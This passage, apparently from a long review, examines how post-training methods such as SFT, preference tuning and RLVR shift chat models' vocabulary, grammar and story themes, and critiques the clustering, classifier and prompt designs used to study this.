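The shift in vocabulary extends beyond a few notorious words and beyond Llama. Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, had the base and chat versions of six models from different developers continue 42,000 medical abstracts from before ChatGPT. They measured the share of short passages that contained each word in human text (*H*), base-model text (*B*) and chat-model text (*C*), and gave the word this score:

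min(*C* − *H*, *C* − *B*) − max(0, *B* − *H*)

Suppose a word occurs in 1% of the human passages, 2% of the base model's and 5% of the chat model's. The chat model's rate is 4 points above the human rate and 3 points above the base model's, so the first term is 3. The base model's rate was already 1 point above the human rate, which lowers the score to 2. A high score therefore means that most of the overuse appeared during post-training.

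The highest-scoring words included "furthermore", "additionally", "highlight" and "crucial", along with ordinary ones such as "to" and "these". Ming and colleagues also looked up the origins of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that the chat models favored. With few exceptions, post-training moved the models from Germanic words toward Romance ones (those that came into English from French or Latin), such as "enhance". This shift fits the overuse of nominalizations.

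Llama was a partial exception. The Romance share rose among its nouns and adverbs but fell overall, because the chat version used fewer of both.

Ming and colleagues suggest that the models moved toward a language of prestige. French was once the language of England's ruling class, and words from it still sound formal. Raters might take formality as a sign of quality, but the study had no raters. Ming and colleagues use "preference learning" broadly to mean post-training, and they acknowledge that their score cannot separate instruction tuning from preference tuning. The abstracts are all medical, so the same shift may not occur in fiction or conversation.

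Raters see the length and layout of an answer as well as its words. Juzek and Ward cite a 2024 study, *From Lists to Emojis*, as showing that slight preferences for features such as bold type and emojis can greatly change a model's behavior. The formula predicts that if raters choose answers with bulleted lists 60% of the time and *β* is 0.1, a model that used lists in 10% of its answers will use them in about 87%.

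Clark and colleagues also cite 2024 research that found that training on human feedback rewards longer answers. This could affect grammar that no rater considered. Raters may prefer detailed answers, and these may contain more participial clauses, which writers often use to add a detail to a finished sentence. If so, training would reward the clauses along with the detail. Comparing preferred and rejected answers of the same length would help separate a preference for the clauses from a preference for longer answers.

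### Rewards for short answers

Some rewards have the opposite effect. Clark and colleagues suspected that recent models write dense prose partly because developers train them to solve problems with as few tokens as possible. They tested this by training Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small chat model, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. A program checked the sentences, so this was RLVR, not preference tuning.

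Most of the events had a shorter and a longer correct phrasing, such as one without an optional "that" and one with it. Clark and colleagues varied the penalty for length and trained the model both with and without a KL penalty. With neither penalty, both phrasings earned the same reward, so nothing in the training favored either one, and the model's preference for the shorter phrasing ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random seed.

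Without the KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty tested made the model choose the shorter phrasing almost every time, and over 98% of the time for the two constructions with an optional "that". With the KL penalty, the preference for shorter phrasing grew more gradually as the length penalty increased, as the formula for *π*\* predicts.

People sometimes include "that" and sometimes leave it out, and they tend to include it when the words after it are hard to predict. The trained model's sentences were all correct English, but it almost always made the same choice, unlike human writers. It also began to leave out "that" after "sure" and "so", which had not been part of the training. But of four unrelated constructions, only possessives became shorter, and only without the KL penalty.

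The experiment shows that a reward can change grammar even if nobody judges the prose, but not that this happened to any commercial model. The Olmo 3 family provides some indirect evidence of such an effect, since the use of rare word pairs increased from the base model to Instruct and again to the reasoning version, Think, although Instruct and Think also had different SFT examples. In the OLMo 32B checkpoints that Li and colleagues tested, RLVR hardly changed the style of fiction, so training on checkable tasks probably affects style more when it is extensive or penalizes length.

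### Lighthouse keepers named Elias

Chat models also repeat the same story elements, and researchers disagree about whether anyone has traced this repetition to preference data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from different developers only to write a story, and collected 20,000 stories. At least one of 11 words occurred in 88.3% of them. "Lighthouse" was in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. Individual models favoured different names, but nearly all of them used most of the words.

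These words are rare in human fiction. "Elias" occurred 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories and 2.7 times per million in a collection of contemporary novels. The name was about as rare in the web text used to train Olmo 3, the only one of the four models with public training data. Hamilton and Mimno therefore searched its post-training data, which contains 78,958 stories. They counted only the preferred answer in each preference pair.

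| Olmo 3 training data | Stories | Stories with any of the 11 words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

The paper's abstract says that the words occur in preference data that all current models have probably used. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes the study as tracing the pattern to its source documents. The counts do not support either attribution. The words make up a larger share of the DPO stories, but most of the stories that contain them are in the SFT data. The 11 words also include "baker", "mayor" and "librarian", so many of these stories may not involve lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno themselves conclude that the frequency of the words in the training data cannot explain how often the models use them.

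More importantly, DPO learns from the difference between preferred and rejected answers. If 8.0% of the rejected stories also contained one of the words, there would have been no particular reason for DPO to promote those words. Hamilton and Mimno did not count the rejected stories, so their figures do not show whether raters favored these elements.

A small share of the training data could still have a large effect. If the starting model used one of the words in 3.9% of its stories, raising this to 88.3% would take a reward advantage of about 0.52 with *β* at 0.1, which means raters would have to prefer such stories 63% of the time. Hamilton and Mimno suggest a reason for such a preference. Much of the fiction in the post-training data is fan fiction or has adult content, and if training discourages both, gentle stories, such as one about a lighthouse keeper, are among the safer ones left.

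The comparison may also overstate the puzzle. Many of the training stories involve characters from cartoons and video games, probably because users asked for them. The few generic stories in the data are the relevant examples when someone asks only for "a story", and the 11 words may be much more common in those. Giving the same five prompts to Olmo 3's SFT, DPO and final checkpoints would show at which stage the lighthouses appear. Removing the 3,053 stories that contain the words and repeating the training would show whether those stories are the cause.

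### Unpublished preference data

Such experiments are possible for Olmo 3 because its developers published the data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the judgments behind their main chat models, so outsiders can't check whether the preferred answers contained more participial clauses or more uses of "camaraderie" than the rejected ones. That comparison would be the most direct evidence on Reinhart and colleagues' suggestion that human preferences are responsible.

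The instructions that raters received are mostly unknown too, so it is usually unclear whether a company chose part of its model's style deliberately, by telling raters to reward warm, thorough answers, or got it by accident when it asked only about accuracy. Without the value of *β* and the length of training, nobody can calculate how much a known preference would have changed a particular model.

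It is also unclear how many of the judgments came from other chat models. UltraFeedback shows that developers can use GPT-4 as a rater. If several companies use the same model as a rater, they will reward the same wordings, and their chat models could become more alike even if they share no SFT examples or human raters.

Researchers could answer some of these questions with public preference data. They could count Biber features in preferred and rejected answers of equal length. They could then train two copies of one SFT model, one on the original pairs and the other on pairs in which both answers have the same number of participial clauses. If only the first copy began to overuse these clauses, raters' choices would be the cause in that model. This would not show where GPT-4o's participial clauses came from, because its raters may have had different tastes and its SFT examples are also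 secret.

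## What clustering can and cannot prove

Rallapalli and colleagues conclude from their trees that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning push models toward similar styles. To show from clustering that preference tuning made chat models alike, a researcher has to rule out chance, the way of measuring style, the prompts and other parts of post-training as causes of the groups.

Even a real cluster doesn't show that training made its members more alike. Suppose that, on a single scale, two base models are at 0 and 2 and their chat versions are at 20 and 22. A clustering program will put the chat models in one group and the base models in another. But the chat models are still 2 apart, so post-training moved both in the same direction without bringing them closer together. To show convergence, a study has to compare the distance between two chat models with the distance between their base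 versions. Qiu and colleagues measured how such distances changed for Olmo and Tülu, but only from the SFT checkpoints onward.

### Groups that arise by chance

A tree-building program merges sources until only one group is left, so it finds groups in any data, including random numbers. This means that only which sources it groups together can be evidence.

RAID labels six of its 12 sources as chat models. Six sources can be chosen from 12 in 924 ways, so if the labels had nothing to do with style, a given group of six would have a 1 in 924 chance of being all the chat models. Such a group would be strong evidence that the labels are related to style. But Rallapalli and colleagues name only groups of two or three, and small groups of chat models often arise by chance. A given pair has a 23% chance (6/12 × 5/11) of being two chat models, and a tree with four separate pairs has a 73% chance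 of containing at least one such pair.

These figures assume that each source is equally likely to resemble any other. GPT-4 and ChatGPT both come from OpenAI and probably share some of their training, so they might well pair up even if chat models had no common style. For this pair, 23% is far too low. The same problem affects larger groups. If GPT-4 and ChatGPT always go together, a group of six that includes them has a 1 in 210 chance of containing the right four of the other ten sources.

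A shared maker can also reduce the chance of a chat cluster. If models tend to resemble their relatives, MPT-Chat should be close to MPT, and Mistral-Chat to Mistral. If the two chat models instead merged with each other before either merged with its own base version, that would be stronger evidence of a chat style than the calculation with random labels suggests.

A permutation test turns this reasoning into a *p*-value. The researcher calculates how much closer chat models are to one another than to the other sources, then repeats the calculation for all 924 possible ways to assign the six chat labels. If nine assignments, including the real one, give a difference at least as large as the real difference, the *p*-value is 9/924, or about 0.01.

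To account for models that share a maker, the program can swap labels only between the base and chat versions of the same model. RAID has just two such pairs, Mistral and MPT, which allow only four assignments, so even a perfect result would have a *p*-value of 0.25. Six pairs would allow 64 assignments and a *p*-value as low as 0.016. Ming and colleagues could run this test on the medical abstracts they already have from six pairs.

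Resampling checks whether a group depends on the particular texts in a collection. A program draws titles at random, with repeats, until it has as many as before, then rebuilds the tree from the texts for those titles. It does this many times and counts how often the group reappears. RAID has about 1,700 titles per genre, so the average of a feature with a standard deviation of 8 has a standard error of only 0.2. Most groups would therefore reappear almost every time, even if the prompts had caused them. Redrawing companies instead of titles would better test whether the next company's chat model would join the group, but RAID has too few companies for this to work well.

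*Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?* (2025) uses another kind of baseline. It compares how human texts group together before GPT paraphrases them, after it does, and after it paraphrases its own paraphrases. If GPT wrote like people, the first round of paraphrasing should change the groups about as much as the second. It did not, so GPT's text differed from human text by more than paraphrasing alone would explain. This is evidence that GPT writes differently from people, but it does not show whether different chat models write alike.

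Rallapalli and colleagues don't report a permutation test or resampling for their groups. Even so, chance probably doesn't explain everything chat models have in common. Nearly all the chat models that Reinhart and Nieth and their colleagues tested overused nominalizations and participial clauses, even though the models came from several companies and responded to quite different prompts.

### How the choice of measures changes the result

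In *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts*, Zanotto and Aroyehun (2025) analyzed the same 467,985 RAID texts with ten other measures. They found that text from chat models tended to be closer to human text than text from the other models was. This seems to contradict Rallapalli's trees, which often grouped human text with base-model text.

Much of the contradiction comes from the sampling settings. The table gives five of the ten averages for human text and for Mistral's base and chat versions, both sampled without a repetition penalty. Tree depth measures how deeply the parts of a sentence are nested, and sentence similarity measures how close in meaning a text's sentences are to one another.

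| Measure | Human | Base, greedy | Chat, greedy | Base, random sampling | Chat, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per text | 301 | 316 | 205 | 286 | 211 |
| Words per sentence | 23.5 | 50.7 | 23.2 | 21.3 | 22.1 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Tree depth | 6.8 | 10.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Under greedy decoding, the base model's text is repetitive and its sentences run on, so the chat version is closer to human text on eight of the ten measures. Under random sampling, the base model is closer on six. The counts are the same for MPT and MPT-Chat. The decoding method can therefore determine which version looks more human.

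Rallapalli and colleagues averaged over the settings, which can hide these problems. The base version of Mistral had type-token ratios of 0.24 and 0.60 without the repetition penalty, and 0.78 and 0.85 with it. Their average is 0.62, close to the human 0.64, although three of the four ratios differ from the human figure by at least 0.14. Base models may therefore have landed near human text in the trees partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the average.

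Zanotto and Aroyehun's results on variability are also mixed. On the ten measures, models varied less than people. On StyleDistance embeddings, chat models varied about as much as people and much more than their non-chat versions. But Li and colleagues used the same kind of embedding for fiction and found that OLMo's post-trained checkpoints varied less than the base model.

The two studies define variability differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues used the variance of the texts' style. Zanotto and Aroyehun calculated each text's distance from its source's average, then took the standard deviation of those distances. If every text were 10 from the average, in various directions, this score would be 0. Four texts at distances of 1, 1, 1 and 5 would score 1.7, although they are much closer together. Zanotto and Aroyehun also don't mention standardizing their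 ten measures. Without it, the distances would depend mostly on text length, because length runs to hundreds of words while the type-token ratio never exceeds 1.

Two models can vary by the same amount and still write in very different styles. The similar variability of newer models is therefore not evidence that they are becoming more alike, although it has been interpreted that way.

Biber features, commercial detectors and style embeddings of *New Yorker* stories all provide evidence that post-training moves models away from at least some human writing. The evidence that chat models resemble one another depends much more on the choice of measure, since Qiu and colleagues found that these models share much of their grammar but few of their stock openings and closings.

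### Why an accurate classifier is not evidence of a cluster

A clustering program groups sources without using labels for which ones are chat models, whereas researchers train a classifier on those labels to find whatever separates the two groups. With enough features, a classifier can always find a difference. If each of the 12 sources is a single point with 67 averages, a weighted sum of the features can almost certainly separate any six sources from the other six, so all 924 divisions would appear to separate perfectly.

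Testing on new texts prevents some of these accidental successes, but not all. Suppose a researcher divides chat models into two groups by the first letter of their names. Sun and colleagues showed that individual chat models are easy to recognize. A classifier could therefore learn each model's habits and assign most new texts to the right group, even though neither group has a style of its own.

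Rallapalli and colleagues trained a random forest to tell RAID's human texts from its model texts. The classifier's most important feature was the type-token ratio, although the models' ratios as a whole were neither higher nor lower than the human ones. Human ratios fall in a narrow range, while the model averages reported by Zanotto and Aroyehun fall on both sides of it, from 0.10 for GPT-2 with greedy decoding to 1.00 for MPT with a repetition penalty. A classifier can label both extremes "model" even though texts that repeat nearly every word don't form a natural group with texts that repeat almost none.

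A stricter test would be to train a classifier to tell base text from chat text using several companies' models, then apply it to text from another company's models. If it still worked, the chat models would have something in common. Reinhart and colleagues came close when they applied a classifier trained on Llama text to GPT-3.5's abstracts, where it did somewhat better than chance. The 99% accuracy that Colando and colleagues report is weaker evidence of a shared style, because their student reports and model texts also differed in genre.

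### Differences between the prompts

Researchers usually give base models a text to continue and chat models an instruction, so the two differ in their task as well as their training. For abstracts, book summaries, poems and recipes in RAID, Dugan and colleagues also named a website, such as poemhunter.com, only in the continuation prompts. They had found that naming the source helped base models a great deal. In the other four genres, both prompts name the source. If this difference helped to separate base and chat models, the separation should be sharper in the first four genres. Researchers could check this in the existing trees.

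Prompts can also make chat models look alike in studies without base models. For stories, Nieth and colleagues started every model's answer with "Certainly, here is my answer:". Fortier and colleagues found that a similar opening made even base models' metaphors more uniform, so this opening may have strengthened whatever assistant style the seven chat models shared.

The solution is to give both versions both kinds of prompt. The table shows invented rates of nominalizations per 1,000 words.

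| Model | Text to continue | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 20 | 26 |
| Chat | 34 | 44 |

The usual comparison is 20 against 44, a difference of 24. When both models get the same prompt, the difference is 14 or 18, and the rest comes from the prompt. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses this design to study how models predict decisions. It tests base and chat versions with and without a chat template, the formatting that marks the user's and assistant's turns.

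*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) also tests every checkpoint with and without the chat template, measuring how firmly each model favors an answer. The chat versions of Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 were about as firm without the template as with it, so training accounts for their extra firmness. The chat versions of Qwen 2.5 and Mistral were firmer with the template. If style behaves the same way, the prompt's effect will differ between model families, and researchers will have to measure it for each.

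The chat template clearly affects how varied a model's writing is. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares stories that chat models wrote by continuing a text with stories they wrote from a chat prompt, and the chat template typically made the stories less varied. *The Price of Format* (2025) keeps each model's SFT data fixed and changes only the prompt. Full chat templates again produced less varied answers than a minimal prompt, and larger Qwen 3 models showed the same gap as smaller ones.

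Some base models can't use a chat template. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of Qwen3 1.7B produced gibberish when given one because it had never learned what the special markers mean. The paper suggests showing the base model a few examples in a matching format instead, though the model may also copy their style. Li and colleagues gave OLMo's base model only the story in their main test, but in a separate control they added the instruction as plain text, which requires neither a template nor examples.

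Different prompts cannot explain the whole effect of post-training. OLMo's SFT and DPO checkpoints received identical prompts, and their styles still differed.

### A result that reversed

In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, July 2026), a difference between base and chat models changed direction once the analysis accounted for the structure of their replies. The study examined how much grammar a reply shares with the message it answers. People tend to reuse each other's constructions in conversation. After "I gave you the book", a speaker is more likely to say "you sent your mother the letter" than "you sent the letter to your mother".

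The study covers eight pairs of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models replaced one speaker in 707 short English dialogues, from the sixth turn onward. A program broke each sentence into grammatical rules, such as "a noun phrase can consist of an article and a noun". Eberstadt then counted how many rules from the human's last message recurred in the reply.

The chat model reused a larger share of the rules than the base model in all eight pairs. The share rose from 16.3% to 25.7% in Llama 3.2 1B and from 16.7% to 18.9% in Gemma 3 1B. If post-training had no effect, the probability that all eight pairs would change in the same direction would be 2 in 256 (*p* = 0.008). Across all the pairs, the odds that a rule recurred were 1.56 times as high for chat models as for base models.

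However, the chat models' replies also shared more rules with unrelated messages from other conversations, because they contained more kinds of rules. If replies drew their rules at random from 50 equally common ones, a reply with five different rules would contain any particular rule 10% of the time, and one with ten would contain it 20% of the time, even though neither copied anything. When Eberstadt compared replies with the same number of rules, the chat models' odds were 0.60 times those of the base models.

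The adjustment also changed the comparison with people. Before it, base models reused grammar at close to the human rate, and every chat model reused it more often. After it, every base model was well above the human rate, and the chat models were closer to it. Three of the Gemma chat models showed no detectable difference from people.

Both results are correct. Post-training did increase the total overlap, and a reader would encounter that overlap whatever its source. But the increase came from replies with more structure, not from a stronger tendency to reuse the other speaker's grammar. Eberstadt treats the adjusted figures as descriptive, not as the causal effect of tuning, because tuning may have changed the amount of structure. The models' replies were also limited to 40 tokens, while the human replies were not.

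Eberstadt measured overlap with a conversation partner, but the same problem can arise when researchers compare models. Two chat models may share many constructions just because both write fuller answers. Counting features per 1,000 words corrects for length but not for what the extra text contains. A study could check for this by reporting its results with and without matching the texts for length and structure.

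### Separating SFT from preference tuning

Even with matching prompts, comparing base and chat models shows only the effect of post-training as a whole. Zanotto and Aroyehun attribute the greater variability of chat models to RLHF, but they did not test this, and RLHF can't be the direct cause in every model. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) classifies RAID's Mistral chat model as trained with SFT only, and GPT-4, Llama 2 and Cohere's command as trained with SFT and RLHF. If Mistral's chat model belongs in the same cluster as the other three, a model can be in the cluster without preference tuning of its own. Mistral's model might still have acquired a style that RLHF created, if its SFT examples included answers from a model like ChatGPT. But learning from another model doesn't always lead to the same style. Qwen and Gemma both learned from other models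 and still wrote very differently.

The checkpoint studies come closer to separating the causes, but each stage combines a method with its own data. A decisive experiment would start from one base model, preferably with pretraining data from before ChatGPT, and train it on every combination of several SFT and preference datasets. People would write the answers in some SFT datasets, and a chat model would write them in the others. Two independent groups of raters would each produce a preference dataset, and a third would have the preferred answer in each pair chosen at random. Training on the third would show any effect of the training procedure itself.

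The table gives invented results in nominalizations per 1,000 words, for a base model with a rate of 20.

| SFT answers written by | No preference tuning | Rater group 1 | Rater group 2 | Random judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22 | 30 | 29 | 22 |
| A chat model | 32 | 40 | 39 | 32 |

In this example, SFT on a chat model's answers adds 10 nominalizations compared with SFT on human answers, regardless of the preference tuning that follows. Tuning on each group of raters' judgments adds another 7 or 8, and tuning on random judgments adds none. SFT and preference tuning would therefore both contribute to the style, and independent groups of raters would be shifting it in the same direction. If the top row stayed at 22 throughout while the bottom row rose to 40, preference tuning would only be strengthening a tendency that the chat model's answers had introduced.

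All eight models would need the same prompts, with and without a chat template. The experiment would also need several human reference groups, because OLMo's training moved it away from *The New Yorker* and toward Tell Me a Story. Each combination should be trained at least three times with different random seeds, for at least 24 training runs in all, because Clark and colleagues found that the seed alone could determine which of two phrasings a model used when the reward favored neither.

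A second base model from another company would test whether preference tuning makes models alike. Researchers would measure the distance between the two models after SFT and again after preference tuning. If the distance shrank only when both models learned from the same judgments, shared data would be the likely cause. If it also shrank when each model learned from a different group of raters, tastes shared by both groups would be a better explanation.
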